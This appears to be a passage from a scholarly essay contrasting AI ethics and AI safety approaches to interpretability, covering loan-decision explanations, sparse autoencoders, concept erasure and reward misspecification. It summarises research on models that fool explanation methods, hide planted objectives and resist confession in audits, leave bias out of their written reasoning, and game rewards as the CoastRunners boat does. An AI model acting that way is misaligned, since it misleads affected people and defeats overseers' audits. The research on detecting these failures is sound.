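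Suppose a bank approves applicants who score at least 45 points. It gives one point for each €1,000 of yearly income and four for each year in the current job. It subtracts one for each €1,000 of debt and 15 if the applicant lives in a certain district. A neural network would be harder to read, but a simple rule lets us check the explanations. One applicant scores 32, against an average of 53.5.

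| Detail | Applicant | Average | Effect on score | SHAP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €42,000 | +1 per €1,000 | −2 |
| Time in job | 4 years | 5 years | +4 per year | −4 |
| Debt | €9,000 | €7,000 | −1 per €1,000 | −2 |
| Lives in the district | Yes | 10% do | −15 | −13.5 |

Because the bank's rule is simple, LIME should roughly recover the fourth column. If the details vary independently, SHAP produces the last column, whose shares add up to the 21.5-point gap between the applicant's score and the average. Under both methods, her address is the main reason for her low score.

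The counterfactual search has several possible answers. She would have reached 45 points with €13,000 more income, or by paying off her debt and staying one more year in her job. She would have reached 47 by living elsewhere. The bank decides which change counts as the smallest, because it chooses d, which sets how much debt is equivalent to a change of address. She can act on the answer about debt, but the answer about the district gives her grounds for a complaint. If the bank reports only the debt, it tells her the truth but withholds the more important fact.

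### Explanations that mislead

A dishonest bank could also design its model to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the fact that both methods test a model on artificial files, which often look unlike those of real people. They trained a detector to tell the two apart, so that their model could apply a discriminatory rule to real files and a harmless rule to artificial ones. On data about criminal risk and credit, the decisions about real people depended entirely on race or gender, yet the explanations often attributed them to an irrelevant detail. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. A year later, Slack and colleagues showed that developers can manipulate counterfactual explanations as well. They trained models under which two groups seemed to need equal effort to gain approval, but after a slight change to the input, the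 search for a counterfactual found a much easier route for the favoured group.

Explanations can also be unfaithful when nobody intends to deceive. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. When they erased what the classifier had learned by replacing its settings with random numbers, some of the methods still produced nearly the same highlights. A person looking at those highlights would have learned something about the picture but very little about the model.

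In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanation is the wrong approach to serious decisions. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be identical to the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some cases, and if it is wrong for one in ten, an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Rudin also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate.

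Rudin's argument is strong for loans, where the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful facts. If the bank publishes the scoring rule above, the applicant doesn't need LIME to find the 15-point deduction. The deduction may still be unfair, but the bank can't easily hide it. Her remedy can't be applied to large language models, which most worry safety researchers, because nobody knows how to build a capable one out of short, readable rules.

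### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A model that had learned to deceive would presumably behave well whenever it expected a test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems* and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. He says the answers may be informative but are plainly unreliable. Even an honest model can learn the wrong goal, like the agent that kept collecting keys. Safety researchers therefore want evidence from inside the model.

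Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The field has developed somewhat separately from older work on explanation, partly on blogs and forums. They searched one academic database and found 960 works from 2024 on interpretable machine learning and 23 on mechanistic interpretability.

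The basic unit is the feature, a property that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over a combination of neurons. Amodei's colleagues found that most neurons in language models were uninterpretable for this reason.

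Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the combinations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which they train on the internal activity of the first:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d z+b_d,\qquad \min\ \|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The vector x records the activity of the model's neurons at one moment. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer vector z, in which ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then computes an approximation of x from z. It learns W and b during training. The first part of the final expression penalises bad reconstructions, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises activity in z. Training therefore leaves most entries of z at zero for any given input, and each entry tends to respond to something more specific than a neuron does. Researchers then name each entry they study by looking at the texts that activate it, often with the help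 of another AI model.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers can amplify a feature to see what it does. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A circuit is a set of connected features that together perform a task. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates the "Texas" feature, which together with the "capital" feature activates the "Austin" feature. Amodei reported in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected there to be millions.

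Mechanistic interpretability researchers hold explanations to a demanding standard of faithfulness. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity at each layer. An account of a loan model could predict every decision in the bank's records and still describe the wrong steps. The error might show only in a recession, when the model's actual steps lead to different decisions from the ones the account predicts.

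### Audits of models with planted aims

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim that others had deliberately hidden in a model (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which predict human preferences and whose scores developers use to train other models. The language model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It also began to exploit flaws that this second stage had left out, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

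Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. With so few teams and so many methods, the experiment is better evidence for giving auditors this kind of access than for any single technique.

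*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured the tools separately. The researchers built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Many confessed when asked, so the researchers trained all of them to stop confessing, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if at least one was correct.

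The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool was a second AI model that wrote a wide variety of texts for the target to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, and altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest reduced success to 22.3%. Tools that used the target's internals did help with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%.

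These figures are discouraging for mechanistic interpretability, but they partly reflect the investigator's mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence and still not help, because the investigator used it too little, could not distinguish that evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A stronger model or a human expert might have done better. The figures may also overstate how well the tools would detect an aim that developed by accident, because researchers planted these behaviours with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces.

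Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar view of sparse autoencoders in 2025. The team found that simpler probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Others have continued to find uses for them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites attempts to use them to strengthen a model's refusals, remove knowledge from a model and filter training data, as well as theoretical work on their limits. As an alternative source of evidence, safety researchers can monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A paper cited in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, calls this opportunity "new and fragile".

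### Why one explanation does not serve both purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that much of the earlier research was meant to explain a network's results for some task, such as a medical diagnosis, whereas they want to explain the network itself. The two purposes also differ in who needs the explanation and what that person must do with it.

| | Explaining a decision | Detecting misalignment |
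|---|---|---|
| Audience | The person affected, and any lawyer, regulator or judge who takes up the case | The developer's safety team or an outside auditor |
| What needs explaining | One decision and the personal data behind it | The model's aims and computations, including in situations it has not yet met |
| Test of success | The person understands the reason and can contest it or act on it | The auditor finds hidden aims that are really there, with few false alarms |
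| Access | The person gets an explanation; a regulator or court may see trade secrets | Auditors need the model's internals and preferably its training data, which the developer usually controls |

A refused loan applicant may correctly learn that the bank would have approved her with no debt and one more year in her job. This explanation is almost no help to a safety researcher who wants to know whether the model favours borrowers who pay off one loan with another, or what it will do in a recession, because the counterfactual search covered only files close to the applicant's under present conditions.

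Suppose the researcher finds a feature that responds to borrowers of this kind and shows that it leads to approvals. This is an important discovery about the model, but the feature may have played no part in the applicant's refusal. If it did, she still needs someone to translate it into facts about her income, debts and address. The Court of Justice did not accept an algorithm as an explanation for a phone customer, and it would be very unlikely to accept a catalogue of 30 million features.

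A reassuring result from one kind of check can be just as hard to transfer to the other. If the bank wants to avoid lending in a certain district and its model does so, an audit for misalignment would find nothing wrong because the model has no hidden aim, but the applicant would still have good reason to complain. The definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems* also excludes this case. Conversely, a model could make fair loan decisions with accurate explanations for years while having learned a goal that becomes harmful only when the bank gives it more power.

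The two purposes are most alike in their need for faithful explanations. Methods that only compared inputs with outputs failed to expose Slack and colleagues' misleading model, but an expert who could examine its internals would have a good chance of finding the detector and the second rule. The Court's ruling already allows a regulator or judge to see material that a company wants to keep secret. With that access, an expert could check on the applicant's behalf whether the network had reconstructed her ethnicity from her address.

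Both researchers could therefore agree on a statement such as "the reason the bank gives matches the computation behind the refusal, even if the bank or the model has something to hide". For one kind of problem, this statement would meet the first test of a joint agenda. The ethics researcher would still not know which reasons are acceptable, and the safety researcher would still not know what the model will do next.

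### Amodei's treatment of the two purposes

*The Urgency of Interpretability* is a useful test of how much common ground AI ethics and AI safety share, because Amodei argues that many risks of AI result from opacity and would be easier to address with better interpretability. He discusses misalignment first and at greatest length. He worries that models could learn to deceive people or seek power, and that nobody can settle the argument about this danger without seeing what happens inside them. He then discusses misuse, where seeing inside a model might help developers block ways around its safeguards.

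Amodei then mentions decisions about individuals, in a passage on industries that cannot yet use AI. He cites mortgages, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, and calls the models' opacity a "legal blocker" to their adoption. Later he writes that Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that particularly value explanations. He thus treats the demand for explanations as a lender's problem, and does not discuss what a refused borrower would need to contest the decision.

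Amodei's long-term goal is a kind of brain scan of AI models that would be very likely to detect lies, power-seeking and weaknesses in a model's safeguards. He wants to keep its results mostly separate from training. If developers train a model directly on the scan's results, the model may learn to pass the scan without improving. Even small corrections based on the scan would gradually make it less trustworthy if repeated.

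This is a good reason for caution, but a bank would be expected to remove ethnicity from its decisions as soon as someone found it there. The bank could correct the model and then check it with a different method, or follow Rudin and replace the network with a scoring rule. A developer who has only one reliable way to look for deceit in a large language model can do neither.

The two purposes also lead to different views of regulation. Amodei thinks it is too early to require companies to scan their models, because it is unclear what such a law should require. He would have them disclose how they use interpretability in testing. The GDPR and the AI Act already give individuals a claim to an explanation, though the science is still developing. This pressures lenders to use models they can explain.

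Mechanistic research could eventually help both groups. If researchers can follow a model's steps from Dallas to Austin, they may one day be able to follow them from a mortgage application to a refusal. Amodei's timetable, however, is for detecting problems in models, which does not require explaining a refusal to the applicant. He expected a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The results of *AuditBench* make that date look optimistic.

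## Interpretability tools that crossed between fairness and safety

Some interpretability tools have moved between fairness research and safety research. One family of methods finds a concept, such as gender, in a model's internal representations and removes it. Researchers first used these methods to reduce gender bias in language software, and later to study why language models refuse requests and what they learn by accident. If sharing tools leads the two fields to work on the same problems, research using these methods should show it.

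### Removing gender from word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that software learns from the words that tend to appear near it. Relationships between words show up as differences between vectors. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is about the same as the difference between "king" and "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in a popular embedding trained on Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" was also about the same as the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They worried that a search engine using these vectors might rank John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages differed only in the name.

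Their remedy began with ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he". They took the difference between the vectors in each pair and extracted the main direction that these differences had in common, g. For every word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part of its vector w that lay along g:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The product w·g measures how strongly the word leans towards one gender, and the division restores the vector's length to one. A further step placed "grandmother" and "grandfather" at the same distance from neutral words such as "babysit". Most crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's 150 strongest she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

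In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the gender bias in word vectors remained after the vectors were edited to remove it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". When they sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters by their edited vectors, the clusters matched the words' original gender leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A program that sorts CVs using the edited vectors could therefore still learn to prefer men based on stereotyped words.

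### Concept erasure

Gonen and Goldberg then helped develop a more thorough method with Shauli Ravfogel and two others. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers, to predict gender from the vectors. It removes the direction the classifier relied on, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats this until no linear classifier does much better than guessing. Each round also removes some useful information, so fewer rounds are better. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the two groups' averages removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier method.

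*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose, Ravfogel and four colleagues, explains why averages are enough. Let X be a vector and Z the group it belongs to. No linear classifier can predict Z from X better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same mean vector:

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=i]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every group } i$$

Belrose and colleagues also derived the smallest edit that achieves this:

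$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

They tested the method on Bias in Bios, a set of short professional biographies that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had presented in 2019 at the conference now called FAccT. The task is to predict a person's profession from the biography. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession correctly. Erasing gender from the representations of BERT, an early language model, reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158.

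The gap compares men and women within a profession, and male and female surgeons can have different mean vectors even when men and women have the same mean across all biographies. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) addresses this by contrasting erasure across the whole dataset with erasure within each category of the task. Fairness researchers have to choose between the two, and the theorem doesn't determine which is appropriate.

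The purpose of erasure also began to widen with *LEACE*, which presents it as useful for fairness and for interpretability, where researchers remove a concept to see how much a model depends on it. In experiments on large language models, erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer made predictions much worse, whereas erasing random directions made little difference.

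Later researchers used related operations to control how chatbots behave. Adding a direction to a model's activations can make it more honest, and removing one can stop it from refusing requests. Nearly the same mathematics can remove gender from a hiring model, which a fairness researcher would usually welcome, and refusals from a chatbot, which a safety team would regard as an attack.

### Editing a language model that screens job applicants

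Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the method to discrimination again in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview, using 111 real CVs from information technology. They changed only the names on the CVs, to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and told the models in four different ways not to discriminate.

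In a bare test, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in both open models and commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page left gaps of similar size.

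Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity to remove the gaps. They used an artificial dataset to estimate what to remove, then tested the edit on the real CVs, which makes the result more convincing. The procedure has four steps, which they repeated at each layer of the model, separately for race and gender.

1. Average the model's activity h(x) over inputs from each of two groups, for example those with White-associated and Black-associated names:

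$$r_+=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_+}[h(x)],\qquad r_-=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_-}[h(x)]$$

2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation σ, so that entries that always vary a lot do not dominate. (The tiny number ε prevents division by zero.) Then scale the result to length one:

$$\tilde d=\frac{r_+-r_-}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde d}{\|\tilde d\|}$$

3. Find the neutral midpoint between the two groups along this direction:

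$$b=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\big)$$

4. Whenever the model runs, move its activity v to the midpoint for both race and gender:

$$v'=v-\sum_{k\,\in\,\{\text{race, gender}\}}\big(\langle v,u_k\rangle-b_k\big)\,u_k$$

Suppose that activity along the race direction averages 3 for the first group and 1 for the second. The edit sets the activity for every CV to the midpoint, 2, so it subtracts 0.7 if a CV produces 2.7 and adds 0.8 if it produces 1.2. Setting the activity to zero would be simpler, but in early trials this damaged Google's Gemma-3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

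The edit lacks *LEACE*'s guarantee. Because of the division by σ, u may not point exactly from one group's average to the other's, so the edit can leave part of the difference in place. It still worked well in practice, with remaining gaps typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. It also reduced bias when the CVs had no names but mentioned a historically Black college, although Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to build it.

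The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.10 percentage points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.48, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.11 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.71. An employer would probably accept the first two losses. But Karvonen and Marks edited only open models, and an employer who rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't access its internals.

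For an ethics researcher, the direction of the gaps raises the question of whether preferring applicants from a group that employers have often turned away is the same wrong as preferring others over them. The edit cannot answer this question, and it moves everyone to the midpoint either way.

### Bias missing from the models' reasoning

The same experiments bear on the safety question of whether people can catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for mentions of race or gender in conditions where the decisions were measurably biased, using both keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's extended reasoning about 63 CVs for which changing the name had changed the decision. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender and justified the choices in neutral terms.

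The interests of the fairness and safety communities come closest when a model's stated reason does not match the computation behind its decision. A rejected applicant would get a plausible but useless explanation, and a safety team relying on the model's written reasoning would have no warning.

Even so, research on the problem has continued in work on both fairness and the reliability of reasoning. On fairness, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models and found that bias in their reasoning steps was only loosely related to bias in their answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested the reliability of reasoning by asking models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and argued coherently each time.

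### Gender as a test case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*

A year before the hiring study, Samuel Marks had removed gender from a model for a different reason. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the features that cause a language model's behaviour, and the connections between them. One application, SHIFT, lets a person delete features that a classifier should not use.

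Marks and colleagues tested it on an extreme version of Bias in Bios. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by learning gender instead of profession, and it mostly did. They identified 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers, read examples of text that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the task, and switched those 55 off. The table shows the results in per cent on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. "Matches gender" is the share of answers that agree with the person's gender, so 50% means no connection.

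| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on male professors and female nurses | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After switching them off and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on the balanced set, for comparison | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, even though its own training data contained no biographies of male nurses or female professors. SHIFT is an advance on group DRO and concept erasure, which need labels for the groups or the concept, because the developer doesn't have to know in advance that gender is the problem.

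Marks and colleagues appear to have used fairness as a convenient test case rather than as their goal. They introduce the experiment as a way to remove "unintended signals". One of their motivating examples is a medical classifier whose data come from different sources. Another is a language model trained on human feedback, which might learn to seek its overseers' approval instead of doing what they want, since the two look alike in training. They do not discuss what happens to a woman whom a recruiter's software fails to recognise as a professor. Open Philanthropy grants for alignment research supported three of the six authors.

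In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025), Marks writes that he mainly focuses on problems in AI safety because that is what he works on. He likes the task of removing misleading cues because it is "simple and concrete". Gender suits this task well because a person can easily recognise a feature that responds to "she" and "her". It would be much harder to distinguish a feature for what is true from one for what people believe, and that distinction is needed to catch a model that tells its overseers what they expect to hear.

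These points don't make the tool less useful to a fairness researcher. But the test used a 70-million-parameter model and two professions, which is very different from a recruitment system. If fairness had been the goal, an obvious next step would have been a larger test on realistic hiring data. Karvonen and Marks did something like that in 2025, with a different technique. Their paper's stated aim is fairness, so a safety researcher's involvement does not by itself show what a project is for.

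### Two communities studying the same language models

These methods also crossed a division within interpretability itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace how mechanistic interpretability developed alongside an older community of language-processing researchers. They find that "mechanistic" is used to describe four things: research on the causal steps inside a network, any research on a network's internals, the work of one social group, or all interpretability research.

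Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on image classifiers from methods that highlight the pixels behind an answer, which had already attracted doubts. This work was new in image research, but when Olah's colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they entered a subject that others had studied since about 2016. Those researchers had run their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and the leading conference on computational linguistics had given the subject a track in 2020.

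Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or outside machine learning, because they feared that language models could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they rarely published in academic venues, and some opposed publishing at all, in case it sped up dangerous capabilities. Many of the established researchers did not know this community existed.

The newcomers then repeated some of the older community's work. That community already knew about linear probes and had argued about whether a probe shows information a model uses or only information it contains. The vectors that steer today's chatbots developed from earlier arithmetic on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a prominent paper on controlling models' representations to improve fairness and safety left out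 about five years of work on the subject.

According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, supporters of mechanistic interpretability replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote in a popular guide that the field feels distinct in its culture and research taste, but this describes a separate group more than it justifies one. Particular results make a better defence. Anthropic's researchers explained how pairs of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, work together, whereas earlier studies had mostly described single heads. Another example is that SHIFT can work without labels. The older community's publication venues also had preprint rules that discouraged submissions until the rules changed.

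Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the older community's side, though they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda. They credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants, and a training programme called MATS has brought in many new researchers. Older researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic, partly to join the conversation and partly because the label attracts students and money. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that some of those students and some of that money could leave if safety researchers lose faith in the approach.

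This split differs from the one between AI ethics and AI safety. Much of the older community studied how models handle grammar and meaning, and only some of its members worked on bias. Concept erasure therefore reached safety researchers largely through language researchers, and less through the ethics conferences.

### Who continued the work

Concept erasure has kept its connection to fairness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* still treats the concept to remove as a sensitive attribute. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) is more abstract and derives *LEACE* and a successor, SPLINCE, as special cases of a general theory. SPLINCE removes a concept while preserving the link between the representation and the task, which matters when, for example, gender and profession are correlated in the data.

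*Sparse Feature Circuits* led mostly to safety research. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites it and continues the search for understandable circuits. Marks and other colleagues extended the idea of SHIFT from classifiers to what language models learn in training. Training a model to write insecure code normally makes it misbehave in unrelated ways as well, and in one experiment they reduced this wider misbehaviour by up to a factor of ten. Marks later contributed to Shenoy, Yang and colleagues' *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which presents a method for making models report behaviours they learned in training. Neither project focuses particularly on gender bias.

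A few people have worked across these lines of research. Belinkov co-wrote *Shielded Representations* (2023), which protects sensitive attributes against classifiers more complex than linear ones. In 2024 he co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Karvonen and Marks thank him for his advice. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI worked on *LEACE* and later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several safety organisations and universities.

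Ethics researchers contributed mainly the problem and the data. Adam Kalai, for example, worked on both the 2016 study of word embeddings and *Bias in Bios*. There is little sign that ethics researchers helped choose the questions in the later safety-funded work. Karvonen was an independent researcher with an Open Philanthropy grant, and Marks was at Anthropic. They cite *Gender Shades* and other fairness research, but a co-author who studied hiring might have insisted on detailed job descriptions, which most of their tests lacked. The hiring study also measured race and gender separately, and such a co-author might have asked about applicants who are both Black and female, since *Gender Shades* had looked at combined groups.

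## Value specification: whose values, and did the system pursue the intended goal

Both communities study cases where a system's proxy objective comes apart from what people really want. A system chooses the option

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a\in A}\hat U(a)$$

where A is the set of options open to it and Û(a) is option a's score on the proxy. People judge the result by something else, U(a). The failure is the gap between U for the best option and U for the one the system chose. The notation leaves open whose judgement U represents. Ethics researchers start from that question, while safety researchers more often take U as given and ask how to make a system pursue it.

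### A hospital algorithm and a racing boat

American hospitals use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra nursing and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such algorithm that affects millions of patients. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They also knew its inputs and what its makers had trained it to predict, which outside researchers rarely know.

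A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

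The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its cost predictions were nearly unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicting costs more accurately would have preserved the bias against Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

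They then trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table shows percentages for the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Algorithm predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
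| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

All three targets are defensible, but the choice among them can nearly double the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues to test a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

The best-known example from AI safety is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most people would try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent learned to get a high score without finishing. It went in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, crashing into obstacles as it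 went.

DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to reward shaping, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping is harmless if every position s has a fixed value Φ(s) and the agent receives only the change in value when it moves. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, the bonus is

$$F(s,s')=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In that case, a boat that returns to where it started gains no reward overall. The targets in CoastRunners gave points every time the boat hit them, so circling became the best strategy.

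### Two diagnoses of each case

A safety researcher would probably say the developers made the same mistake in both cases by optimising a score that did not track their goal. He would take more interest in the boat, because the agent found a strategy its developers had not foreseen. The hospital algorithm only predicts costs, but a later system that controlled appointments and was rewarded for lowering costs might learn to make appointments hard to get. He might also notice that human oversight achieved little. Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, yet 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

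An ethics researcher would find little to study in the boat example, because it harmed nobody. She would recognise the hospital example as what *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls label bias, the use of a biased proxy in place of the ideal target. She would also ask who loses when the target changes. Nobody is worse off if OpenAI corrects the boat's reward, but a care programme has a limited number of places, so a target based on illness gives places to some patients and takes them from others.

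Obermeyer and colleagues call the cost target reasonable, because these programmes exist partly to save money. To the extent that the hospital wanted savings, the algorithm did what its buyers intended, so the result would not count as an accident under the definition in *Concrete Problems*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists the boat under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and discrimination under a separate category.

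### Why error rates cannot all be equal

Changing the target reduced the hospital algorithm's bias in tests, but some conflicts between groups remain even when everyone agrees on the target. The dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, is the standard example. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements were true and that the second led to the first. Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any such tool:

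$$FPR=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\times(1-FNR)$$

The base rate p is the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 350 of them. Because 70% of its high-risk ratings are right, it gives 500 in all. The other 150 go to people who do not reoffend, or 30% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool catches 210. It gives 300 high-risk ratings, and the other 90 go to people who do not reoffend, or about 13% of the 700 non-reoffenders.

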